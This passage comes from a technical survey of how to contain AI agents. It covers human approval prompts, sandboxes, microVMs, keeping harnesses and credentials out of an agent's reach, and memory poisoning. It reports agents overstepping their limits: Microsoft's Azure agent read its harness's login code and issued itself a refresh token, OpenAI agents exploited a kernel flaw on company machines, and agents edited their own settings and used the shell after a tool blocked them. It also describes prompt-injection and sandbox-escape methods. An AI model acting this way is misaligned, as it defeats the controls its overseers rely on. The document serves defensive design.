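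The method works well when the request alone determines the steps, as in forwarding a document, booking a meeting or copying figures from an invoice into a form. In debugging tasks such as the billing repair, the next step also depends on the failing test's output and the source code, both of which are untrusted. The planning model must either read them, in which case hostile text can influence the plan again, or plan the repair without information about what is wrong. A plan can also include the step "run the tests", but the policy checks around that step do not control what the test program does once it starts.

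Lack of adoption is another obstacle. McKerchar reported in 2026 that no mainstream agent harness, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot agent, used CaMeL or the related Dual LLM pattern. Companies can still apply the principle to parts of a job, for example by having a model without tools summarise web pages into a fixed format.

### Asking a person

If the agent's judgement is unreliable, a person could approve each step. Claude Code originally required users to approve every file change, shell command and network connection. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of these requests, and by August the figure was 97%.

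Most of the prompts were for harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own code.

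The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding them as a second check would have reduced the misses from 11.0% to 10.4%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of that gap.

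People review an agent's requests better when the requests are rarer and easier to judge. Users who rejected 3% of permission prompts rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Expertise also matters. Anthropic did not rely on command-by-command approval in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because many Cowork users cannot read shell commands.

When users approve fewer of an agent's actions, they review its work later. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* distinguishes agents whose users approve individual commands from more autonomous ones whose users approve only a finished result, such as a proposed code change or a deployed application. With the second kind, a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone reviews it.

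Microsoft objects that a person who approves every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time". Its Azure agent can currently read freely but must wait for approval before making any change and cannot delete anything, although Microsoft is working on basing approval on the level of risk. Human approval works for actions that are infrequent, hard to reverse and easy to understand, such as merging a finished fix or making a large payment, but it works badly for the hundreds of small commands that lead up to those actions.

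### Waiting for better models

The case for waiting rests on how quickly models have become more resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack in a Gray Swan test succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, and that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. Gray Swan's figures for the later Opus 4.7 were about 0.1% and 5–6%. By the summer of 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

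That last result reflects both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic found that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios with auto mode off. With auto mode on, the attacker made 10 attempts at each scenario, and all 1,290 failed. Even if those attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.2%, which is too high to ignore over thousands of encounters.

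The measured rate also depends on the attacks. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases on the competition benchmark. By September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. Newer models are not always more resistant. In the automated coding test, the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 but in 0.3% against the older Sonnet 5.

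Some failures do not depend on the model's skill at spotting attacks. In the exercise where an employee unknowingly gave Claude Code an attacker's prompt, Claude sent out the cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have sent them too. A more capable model might be suspicious more often, but nothing in the request proved that the user had not meant it.

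Better models are enough by themselves where each failure is minor and reversible, such as a wrong edit to a draft that the user can undo, because a lower failure rate reduces the total harm in proportion. A lower failure rate helps less when one failure could destroy a business. Microsoft says that better models will make mistakes rarer without reducing the damage each one can do. Growing use can also cancel the gain, because a tenfold fall in the failure rate leaves the number of failures unchanged if agents do ten times as much work.

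### Not using an agent

The only way to remove all of an agent's access is not to deploy it, and companies sometimes choose this. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that the potential damage from Claude Mythos Preview was too great to release it, but expected to release models of similar ability once defenders had strengthened critical systems. By September it was offering Fable 5.1 to the public but not Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

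The task is still dangerous without an agent, because somebody has to fix the billing program, and that person will run the tests, install the packages and hold a token that can push code. People also make mistakes and fall for fraudulent messages, though they work more slowly than an agent and usually on fewer things at once. Whether to give an agent access therefore depends on how its risk compares with that of whoever would otherwise do the work, and on the value of work that would otherwise go undone.

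Refusing an agent access makes sense when an ordinary script can do the job, since a script has no judgement for hostile text to mislead. It also makes sense when the worst outcome is intolerable and nobody can limit it, as with an agent that could erase both a hospital's records and every backup. If the hospital can keep the backups where the agent can't reach them, the worst outcome is an interruption while staff restore the records, and the decision may change.

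## Isolating the code an agent runs

The agent that repairs the billing program has to run the tests, so it can in effect run any code. The company can still decide where that code runs and what it can reach. Sandboxes enforce these limits in several ways, which differ mainly in how they use the operating system's kernel.

### The kernel and system calls

The kernel is the central part of an operating system. It controls the computer's memory, disks, network connections and running programs. To open a file or contact a server, an ordinary program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call, which the kernel either carries out or rejects.

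Limits work better in the kernel than in the harness. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a harness can inspect a command before it starts but cannot monitor the programs that command launches. In the billing repair, the harness can inspect only the command that starts the tests, while the kernel receives every request the test code makes to read a file or open a connection.

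The kernel that enforces the sandbox's limits is a very large program with flaws of its own. Code that exploits one of these flaws can gain the kernel's powers and switch off the limits. The sandbox's security therefore depends heavily on how much of the host kernel (the kernel of the machine running the sandbox) the agent's code can reach.

### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs the agent's code as an ordinary program on the host and has the host kernel refuse some of its requests. On macOS, the usual mechanism is Seatbelt, which applies a profile of allowed and denied operations. On Linux, developers combine several mechanisms. Bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the files and network. Landlock limits which folders a program can use and which TCP ports (the numbered endpoints of ordinary internet connections) it can connect to. Seccomp blocks chosen system calls.

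A program can apply Landlock and seccomp to itself without administrator rights, and every program it starts inherits the limits. During the security audit in *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025), testers tried to bypass Landlock with sudo, the command that normally grants administrator rights, and failed every time. But Landlock does not cover UDP network traffic, so the testers used seccomp to block it. Code can escape a process sandbox through a gap like this in the rules or through a flaw in the host kernel.

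Some rules depend on what happens while the code runs. For example, installing packages requires the network, but the tests that follow may not. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) divides enforcement between the kernel and a small supervisor program outside the sandbox. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders the code may write to, on its own through Landlock and seccomp. The supervisor handles the rest. When the code tries to connect to a server on a restricted network, the kernel pauses the call. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against an allowlist and connects using that copy, so the code cannot swap in another address after the check. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule safely, Sandlock refuses the operation.

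The supervisor can also cut off the network when the tests start and hold back the code's file changes until the user accepts or discards them.

Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a program. In Wang and Zheng's benchmark on one workstation, the database Redis handled about 75,200 write requests per second inside Sandlock and 75,500 outside it. A small message and its reply took 55 microseconds over a connection that goes through the supervisor, instead of 20, but this delay is small compared with a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Common tools such as Python and pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

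A process sandbox is convenient for users because the agent works directly on their files with their installed tools, but it takes harness developers a lot of work to build. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that one requires thousands of lines of code, as in Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Some teams choose not to build one. Hermes, one of the largest agents in the study, has no process sandbox and relies on separate execution environments for containment. The developers of another agent, Pi, argue in its documentation that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

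### Containers

A container gives a program its own files and libraries, called an image, and a private view of processes and the network. Docker is the best-known tool for running containers. Code in a container appears to have its own computer, but its system calls go to the host kernel, which it shares with the other programs on the machine. A single kernel flaw is therefore enough to let code escape (Podala Narasimha, 2026, *Containing the Autonomous Operator*). A careless configuration, such as one that exposes the host's files, can also let code out.

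Containers run most Linux software, give every run the same starting point, and use few resources. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in which the AI company DeepSeek trains and tests agents. One server in that system can hold up to 3,200 containers.

Creating the container itself takes little time. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) measured 52 to 65 milliseconds for runc, the low-level program that creates the container. Fetching the image can take much longer. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three large Python packages on a machine that had no copy of the image. The container was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the layer with the packages took 15.0 of those seconds.

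### User-space kernels

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program without the host kernel's privileges. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, but according to *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025), the host still handles some. To escape, code would typically have to take control of the Sentry and then exploit a flaw in the host kernel through the few system calls the Sentry is allowed to make.

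This makes some operations slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of a healthcare deployment, reports that each new connection takes 2 to 5 milliseconds longer and sequential file reads take roughly 20% to 40% longer. These delays matter little to an agent that waits 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model response, but a test suite that reads thousands of files could slow down noticeably. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that gVisor also supports fewer programs than Docker because it does not implement every system call.

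### MicroVMs

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own guest kernel. The processor's hardware keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's. A microVM has only a few simulated devices, so it starts faster than a full virtual machine. Amazon's Firecracker is a common program for running microVMs, and Kata Containers puts each container inside a small virtual machine.

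The agent's system calls go to the guest kernel, and the guest communicates with the host through an interface that *Aquifer* (2026) describes as much smaller and more stable than the one a container uses. Code that takes over the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must exploit another flaw, either in the program that runs the virtual machine or in the host kernel's support for virtualisation (KVM on Linux).

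Each microVM needs memory for its own kernel, and the host has to create virtual processors, disks and network connections for it. In DeepSeek's system, a server that can hold 3,200 containers can hold only 800 microVMs. Users also have to set up file sharing and port forwarding between the host and the microVM.

### How long each takes to start

Published start-up times differ widely, partly because researchers time different things. *Nanvix* (2026) gives median times for cloud services. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product, times the full start of a container, including the work after a virtual machine has booted. Wang and Zheng benchmarked Sandlock and Docker and list round figures for the other systems.

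| Boundary | Wang and Zheng | *Nanvix* | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Not listed | Not listed |
| Docker container | 300 ms | Not listed | 570 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 161 ms | 684 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | 100 ms | 1,055 ms | 2,422 ms |

Firecracker's startup time varies more than twentyfold across the table. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) measured about 95 milliseconds from a request until the microVM was ready, and about 30 milliseconds when the microVM was configured in advance. In the *Nanvix* test, restoring a microVM from a snapshot (a saved copy of a running machine) took 69 milliseconds, compared with 1,055 without a snapshot.

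Start-up time matters more when an agent starts sandboxes often. If an agent runs 200 commands and each gets a new sandbox, a start-up time of 6 milliseconds adds 1.2 seconds, while 1,055 milliseconds adds three and a half minutes. If all 200 commands share one microVM, the agent waits only once, for about a second.

### When the host kernel has a flaw

In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that provides encryption to other programs. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), the flaw affects kernels released since 2017 and lets an ordinary user gain full administrator rights. The lasting fix is a kernel update. If an agent runs hostile code on a host that hasn't been updated, that code could use the flaw to take control of the host.

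A process sandbox and an ordinary container both pass the code's system calls to the flawed kernel, so neither reliably contains it. Either may still contain the code if its seccomp rules block the calls that reach the flawed part, and the CERT Coordination Center recommends such a rule for containers until the update is installed. But someone has to know about the flaw to write that rule, unless the sandbox already blocked those calls because the task didn't need them.

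gVisor holds if the Sentry refuses the dangerous request or handles it without the host. It would fail only if the Sentry's own requests to the host could trigger the flaw.

The microVM contains the code. Its guest kernel may have the same flaw, in which case the code can take over the guest, but CERT Coordination Center states that the flaw gives no direct way to reach the host or other customers' machines from there.

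Other flaws in the host kernel do defeat microVMs. eSecurity Planet's *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems* describes one in KVM that could let an administrator inside a guest run code on the host. Developers fixed it in June 2026, after it had existed for about 16 years. In October, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported a flaw that let a guest read the host's memory in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a cloud company. Researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests. A separate kernel protects against the many flaws that ordinary system calls can reach, but the host still needs prompt updates.

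AI has also made kernel flaws much cheaper to find. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found and exploited 948 distinct flaws that give a user greater privileges, at a cost of about $1,280 each. *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a case in which agents used such a flaw outside a planned search to gain greater privileges on OpenAI's machines.

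This weakens the case for relying on a shared kernel alone to contain code that may be hostile. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel for agents, with gVisor as an intermediate step. Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock does not protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM where hostile customers share machines. Vercel runs each customer's code in a container inside a microVM. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Vercel treats only the microVM as the security boundary and assumes that an attacker may already control everything inside it.

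### Anthropic's three choices

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of three products, depending on where the code runs and what its users can judge.

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers. None of that code runs on the user's computer, so the main concern is protecting Anthropic's infrastructure and keeping customers separate from one another. Each session's file system is temporary, and the agent cannot open files on the user's computer, which limits what it can do.

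Claude Code works on the developer's own machine because it needs the files there. Anthropic first relied on approval prompts, but users became less attentive to them within weeks. It then added a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and write within its workspace, but it has no network access by default. The agent can do most of its work within these limits without asking for approval, and permission prompts fell by 84%, though that figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

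A process sandbox suits this product because it starts quickly and lets the agent use the developer's own tools. It restricts reading less than NVIDIA recommends, which is to block most reads outside the workspace. If the agent can read a file of cloud keys, only the network limit stops it from sending them elsewhere.

Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's computer, and Anthropic gave it a full virtual machine built with the virtualisation software in macOS and Windows. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and can access only the folder the user selects and a folder of Claude settings. It is slower to start and hides the agent's activity from the security software on the host. Anthropic later moved the harness outside so that Cowork could still respond when the virtual machine failed to start, but the code the agent runs is still confined inside.

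Cowork has the stronger boundary because its users often cannot judge whether to allow an exception to a weaker one. Suppose the agent asks to run a command that finds and deletes temporary files. A developer can read the command and see which files it would match, but an office worker may not be able to, so a prompt would interrupt the work without adding protection. Anthropic concludes that in such cases administrators should set a fixed boundary that stays in force no matter what the user clicks.

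Developers' judgement is also less dependable than this division suggests, because they pay less attention to each prompt as they approve more of them. Their ability to understand a command helps only if they read it, so developers who leave an agent to work unattended also have good reason to choose a virtual machine.

### Sharing folders with the sandbox

An agent that edits a user's documents needs some way to reach them. Mounting a folder makes it appear inside the sandbox while the files stay on the host. Cowork offers three modes:

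- Read-only lets the agent consult files without changing them, which suits last year's accounts.
- Read-write lets it create, edit and delete files, which suits a folder of drafts.
- Read-write-no-delete lets it create and edit files but not remove them, which suits a shared archive that it has to update.

The last mode prevents one kind of accident, but an agent that can edit a contract can still replace its text with something wrong, so the user needs a backup.

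The program that checks access to a mounted folder also has to handle symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. For example, a folder called Reports might contain a link to a private folder outside it. If the program checks only the requested path, it allows the request because the path is inside Reports, and the operating system then follows the link and opens the private folder. To prevent this, the program must resolve the link first and check the location it leads to.

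Mounted folders also carry the agent's changes out of the sandbox. If a misled agent adds a harmful script to a project and the developer later runs it, the script runs on the host with the developer's permissions. NVIDIA therefore recommends blocking the agent from changing its own configuration files even inside the workspace.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) avoids sharing the live folder. The system copies the project into a microVM, leaving out credential files, and the agent works on the copy. Its changes come back as a patch, a list of edits. A program outside the microVM accepts or rejects the changes to each file before it writes anything to the real project, and changes to sensitive files need the user's explicit consent. In the billing repair, this would stop the agent from altering the release scripts without the user's knowledge, but catching a permitted edit that calculates the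 discount wrongly would still take tests and a reviewer.

### Discarding the environment

A sandbox that stays in use accumulates downloaded packages, saved credentials and source code from earlier projects. NVIDIA warns that someone who misleads the agent can take material that the current task doesn't need. Podala Narasimha adds that a sandbox shared by several users lets one session contaminate the next. Deleting the environment after each session removes the old material and any harmful program installed there. Files in a mounted folder remain because they are stored on the host.

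Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many servers, has a project called Agent Sandbox for isolating the code an agent runs. It adds a resource type called Sandbox, which represents one isolated environment with a stable identity. An administrator can choose gVisor or Kata Containers as the boundary. Agent Sandbox can also keep a pool of sandboxes running so that new sessions don't have to wait for one to start. Podala Narasimha recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, with no access to the system that manages the servers, but reports no measurements of the overhead.

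DeepSeek's system shows that disposable sandboxes can work on a large scale. Huang and colleagues report that one installation of about 160 servers runs some 3 million sandboxes a day and can create more than 5,000 per second. Most last for many commands, because later steps depend on files and packages from earlier ones, and the system deletes them when their time runs out. For very short tasks, it reuses containers and cleans them between tasks as well as it can. This saves start-up time, but anything the cleaning misses remains for the next task.

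Each new environment also has to load its software again. Sivaraman and colleagues found that loading one large Python package from disk took between 1.0 and 7.3 seconds, while restoring a snapshot that already contained it took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. It is hard to know what the snapshot should contain, because in 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions they studied, the agent used new packages after its first step. Their system, Readie, therefore prepares a small set of snapshots from the packages that about 15,000 earlier scripts used. It picks the snapshot that should start each new script fastest and destroys the container after the script finishes. Readie cut start-up time by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with existing methods that used the same storage.

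### How many developers use a sandbox

Few of these protections help developers who run their agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one and 35 (51%) had never tried one. Of those 35, 60% had not considered it and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Most respondents used Claude Code, and *Harness Engineering* reports that users have to turn on its sandbox themselves.

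Prasakis describes the survey as informal. The respondents came from his professional network, a start-up community and a university course, and a third of them worked in security. Sandboxes may be even less common among developers with no special interest in security.

The 33 current and former users had mostly practical complaints. Eight had trouble with network connections, eight had to set up their tools again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, to fix these problems. It mounts the current folder automatically, makes the sandbox's network ports available on the host, and can save installed packages for later sessions.

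Each convenience reduces isolation. The agent can destroy anything in the mounted folder, and the host can reach a harmful service inside the sandbox. Saving the packages also saves anything harmful that came with them, which a fresh environment would have removed. Prasakis explicitly accepts the first two risks in order to have a sandbox that people will use.

SideKernel and Docker's own agent sandbox each passed 19 of 23 tests of useful features, and three similar products each passed 12. Prasakis designed both SideKernel and the tests. The tests checked only whether each feature existed, not whether developers who had worked without a sandbox would start using one.

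## Keeping the controlling program outside the agent's reach

A developer who uses a sandbox still has to decide where to run the harness, which carries out the agent's actions and applies the rules. The simplest arrangement puts everything on one machine: the harness, its rules, the login code that fetches credentials, and any code the agent writes. Isolating that machine protects other systems from the agent, but leaves the harness exposed to the code it is supposed to control.

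Many of a harness's rules are hooks, which *YUL* (2026) describes as commands that the user supplies and the harness runs at fixed points in the loop. A hook that runs before a tool call can block the call, and the model doesn't control whether the hook runs. But a hook is also a file on a disk, and Microsoft points out that an agent on the same machine can read, edit, stop or bypass it.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. With permission checks bypassed, all three agents could write to their own settings files, although the tests did not check whether the changes took effect. Even in that mode, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but a shell command could write to the same place. In all five runs with a real model, the agent ended up using the shell, four times after the file tool had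 blocked it.

Li and colleagues judge such controls by three long-standing criteria for a reference monitor, the part of a system that checks every access. The agent must be unable to bypass the control or tamper with it, and people must be able to verify that it works. A rule written in the prompt meets none of these criteria. The agent can bypass Gemini CLI's file check because it covers only one of the agent's tools.

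### The agent that issued itself a credential

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent originally ran on the same machine as its harness, a layout Microsoft copied from coding assistants. The harness fetched short-lived GitHub tokens for the agent, so it controlled what the agent could do on GitHub and for how long.

During an early test, one of these tokens expired while the agent was preparing a code change. The agent could read the harness's source code, so it worked out the login procedure and ran it itself. It asked a researcher to complete the login, then saved the new tokens for later use. They included a refresh token, which the agent could use to get further tokens when the current one expired, instead of relying on temporary ones from the harness.

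The agent was only trying to finish its task, and nobody had attacked it. A person took part, so a rule requiring human involvement would not have prevented what happened. Microsoft concluded that better checks inside the harness would not have helped either, because the agent could reach those too.

Microsoft therefore split the system in two. The agent's reasoning and the program that directs it now run in a trusted runtime. Each agent has its own microVM, which runs the code the model writes and the tools it uses, and communicates with the runtime through a narrow interface. Inside the microVM, the agent can read any file, start any process and install any package, but the programs that create the microVM, supply its tools, set its policy and obtain its credentials have no files there. When a token expires, a service outside the microVM now renews it, and the agent finds no login code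 to reuse.

Even with the split, Microsoft later found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still possible through another channel that the hooks did not cover, much like the shell in Gemini CLI.

Other companies have made the same separation, partly for reliability. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's hosted agent service first kept the harness, the sandbox and the session's log in one container. When a container failed, the session was lost. Engineers could investigate a stuck session only by opening a shell in the container, which often held a customer's data. Generated code also ran in the same container as the credentials.

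Anthropic moved the harness and the log out of the container. If a container fails, the harness now reports an error to the model, which can ask for a new container. If the harness crashes, a new copy continues from the log. Sessions also start faster, because the service creates a container only when the agent needs one. The median wait for the first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by over 90%.

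OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* guide accepts running the harness inside the sandbox for convenience when prototyping, but recommends keeping approvals, audit logs and recovery data outside any single container. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes a service in which OpenAI runs the harness and the customer chooses where the generated code runs.

The rules can also be protected on the same machine as the agent. *ActPlane* (2026) has a privileged program load them into the operating system's kernel before the agent starts. The kernel applies them to every program the agent launches, directly or indirectly. The agent can add rules for itself during the task, but it cannot weaken the ones already loaded. This protects the rules unless the kernel is compromised, which may happen when the kernel is shared.

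### Cowork with the loop inside and outside

Anthropic first put the agent loop of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside the virtual machine, alongside the code the agent wrote. This was safer than Microsoft's original layout because the loop had few permissions. The user's stored credentials stayed on the host, where software controlled which folders the virtual machine could access. Code that took over the loop would still have been confined to those folders.

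The layout had an advantage over Claude Code, where a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox. A persuasive injection or a careless approval can therefore get a command run without the sandbox. Cowork's first version had no outside process that could grant an exception. However, the virtual machine's own kernel enforced four of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms, so only the other two would have survived if the agent had taken full control of the virtual machine.

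But Cowork could not explain the problem when the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left code execution inside the virtual machine. When the virtual machine fails in this second layout, only shell commands and generated code stop working. Claude can still talk to the user, work with files in connected folders and fetch web pages.

Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network that generated code can reach. The agent's file and web tools, however, run directly on the computer, where a permission system inside the application enforces the folder and network rules, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. A mistake in that system could expose files that the first layout kept out of the loop's reach. The virtual machine has also been an imperfect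 barrier. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had used Cowork to access a Mac's files, a problem Anthropic only partly mitigated.

Anthropic also moved the local tool servers out of the virtual machine. These are programs on the user's computer that give the agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Inside the virtual machine they were hard to audit, and updates to it could break the software they depended on. Some could not work there because they needed to communicate with a database or another program on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install, and administrators can disable them. Running on the host makes the servers more useful, but it also means a misled agent can call a server that the virtual machine does not confine.

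Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says that new Cowork tasks on individual plans have run in the cloud since October 6, 2026, although existing company deployments can still run locally. In *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee's explanation that users disliked how the local virtual machine took up disk space, drained the battery and slowed their computers, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops.

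In the cloud version, the loop and the generated code again share a temporary sandbox, but the strongest controls remain outside it. All network traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure, and the sandbox never receives the tokens for connected services. To open a file on the user's computer, the agent must go through the desktop app, which limits it to connected folders. The drawback is that Anthropic's servers process any local file the agent opens.

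Cowork's history suggests that the loop can safely run beside generated code if it has no authority worth taking. Anything that can grant access, such as the folder mounts, the network rules and the stored credentials, has to stay out of the code's reach.

### Settings that load before the user agrees

Isolating generated code does not help if the harness acts on a file's instructions before the isolation is in place. Coding agents usually ask whether the user trusts a project folder when they first open it. Until the user agrees, everything in the folder is untrusted, including its configuration, which can, for instance, define hooks that run commands.

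Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user agreed to anything. In the clearest case, Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up and acted on them before asking whether the user trusted the project. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a related flaw in which project settings could redirect the agent's traffic, including its authentication tokens. A setting can therefore be dangerous even if it never runs a command.

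The fix was to wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before reading or acting on a project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project as they would treat an incoming request from the internet. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) gives a similar rule, that a project's files and extensions may grant nothing before the user trusts them. Joshi's own harness passed this check but failed 14 of the 30 on the same list. It passed 11 in total, and the other 5 were not tested.

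The delay gives the user a chance to refuse but does not help them judge whether the settings are safe. Many people will agree just to start work, so the sandbox's limits still need to apply after they agree.

### Files that trusted programs run later

An agent can also affect the host without breaking out of its sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes ways to cross the sandbox boundary in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that vendors issued patches but Google downgraded the two findings about its own products.

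The sandboxes enforced their rules correctly in these cases. The error was to treat the project folder as harmless storage when editors, version-control tools and the harness all read it and act on its contents. NVIDIA explains that many products sandbox only shell commands. Hooks and the commands that start local tool servers often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit their configuration can choose what runs on the host.

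NVIDIA's rule against agents changing configuration files closes this route. The operating system should enforce the rule, no approval prompt should be able to override it, and a user who wants to change such a file should edit it by hand. NVIDIA also recommends running the whole development program and everything it starts inside the sandbox, so that fewer trusted programs remain outside.

Blocking configuration files cannot cover everything, because people will also run the work the agent hands back. Ghosh notes that this work can include automated workflows that run at the next push. Whoever receives it should treat it like code from an unknown contributor.

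*Steerability via constraints* (2026), a paper on overseeing coding agents, describes a strict way to do this. The agent gets a read-only view of the developer's repository, makes its own copy, and cannot write back. The developer fetches the agent's branches by hand at the end of the day and can examine them before merging anything. In the billing repair, fetching the branch would be safe, but running its tests on the developer's laptop would execute the agent's code outside the sandbox. The developer should run them in another disposable environment first.

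### State that outlasts the session

Deleting the sandbox removes what the agent left inside it, but agents increasingly keep project notes, memories of earlier work, transcripts and scheduled tasks outside it. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction in any of these loads again each time the agent starts.

Li and colleagues found that, in all three products, text the agents wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session. Notes in the user's general file appeared in every project. Deleting the file did not fully remove a note, because the session transcript still contained a copy. When a session resumed, all three products also accepted a forged transcript record as a message from the user, in eight of eight runs each. They ignored records in the wrong format, so they checked the format but not who had written the record.

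Memories can also lose their origin, because agents often save a short summary instead of the full text. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a summary of a hostile web page can drop the suspicious wording and the source but keep the recommended action. In a later session, the agent then treats the recommendation as its own knowledge. The proposed fix is to store the source with each memory and not let outside text authorise an action, however useful the text is as information.

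*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tests a similar design, which fixes each memory's origin when the agent saves it. Across eight models, four published attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time against an undefended agent and never in 1,152 attempts against the protected one. Each agent completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks. The design blocks only consequential actions, so a poisoned memory can still bias the agent's answers.

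Microsoft's Azure agent serves a whole team, so a user with few permissions could teach it a habit that later affects an administrator's session. Microsoft now uses each person's role to decide which memories their session can read or change. For transcripts, Li and colleagues recommend recording every tool call in an external log that the agent cannot write to, and verifying what a session loads when it resumes.

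### Testing the boundary

One of Microsoft's review questions is whether the agent can inspect, change or bypass the systems that control its tools, identity, policy and credentials. This question applies to any of these designs.

An agent's ability to inspect its controlling program is not always a flaw. Anthropic published the code of Claude Code's sandbox so that others could audit it, and a sound rule should hold even when the agent has read it. Inspection becomes dangerous when it reveals a secret or, as in the Azure incident, a login procedure that the agent can complete.

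To check whether an agent can change the harness, a developer can list the harness's program files, settings, hooks, memories and logs, then try to alter each one from inside the sandbox. To check whether the agent can bypass the harness's restrictions, the developer can try every forbidden action with every available tool, since blocking an action in one tool may not block it in the others.

A script should make these attempts in place of the model, as in many of Li and colleagues' experiments. When they used a real model for a task that involved an internal server, Claude Code's agent never tried to connect in five runs, but a scripted shell command connected. Testing only with the model would have missed the lack of a control, and the agent might try to connect with a different prompt or a later model.

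## Letting an agent use credentials without holding them

Moving the harness out of the sandbox keeps its login code and stored credentials away from the agent, but programs inside the sandbox still have to log in to other services. Git, the version-control program that sends code to a repository, must prove to GitHub that it may push the branch containing the billing repair. Developers usually give Git a token for this, which any other program in the sandbox can then copy.

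An agent can get a service to accept requests authenticated with a credential without possessing the secret itself. A credential broker, a program outside the sandbox, makes this possible by adding the real secret to approved requests.

### The older model of ssh-agent

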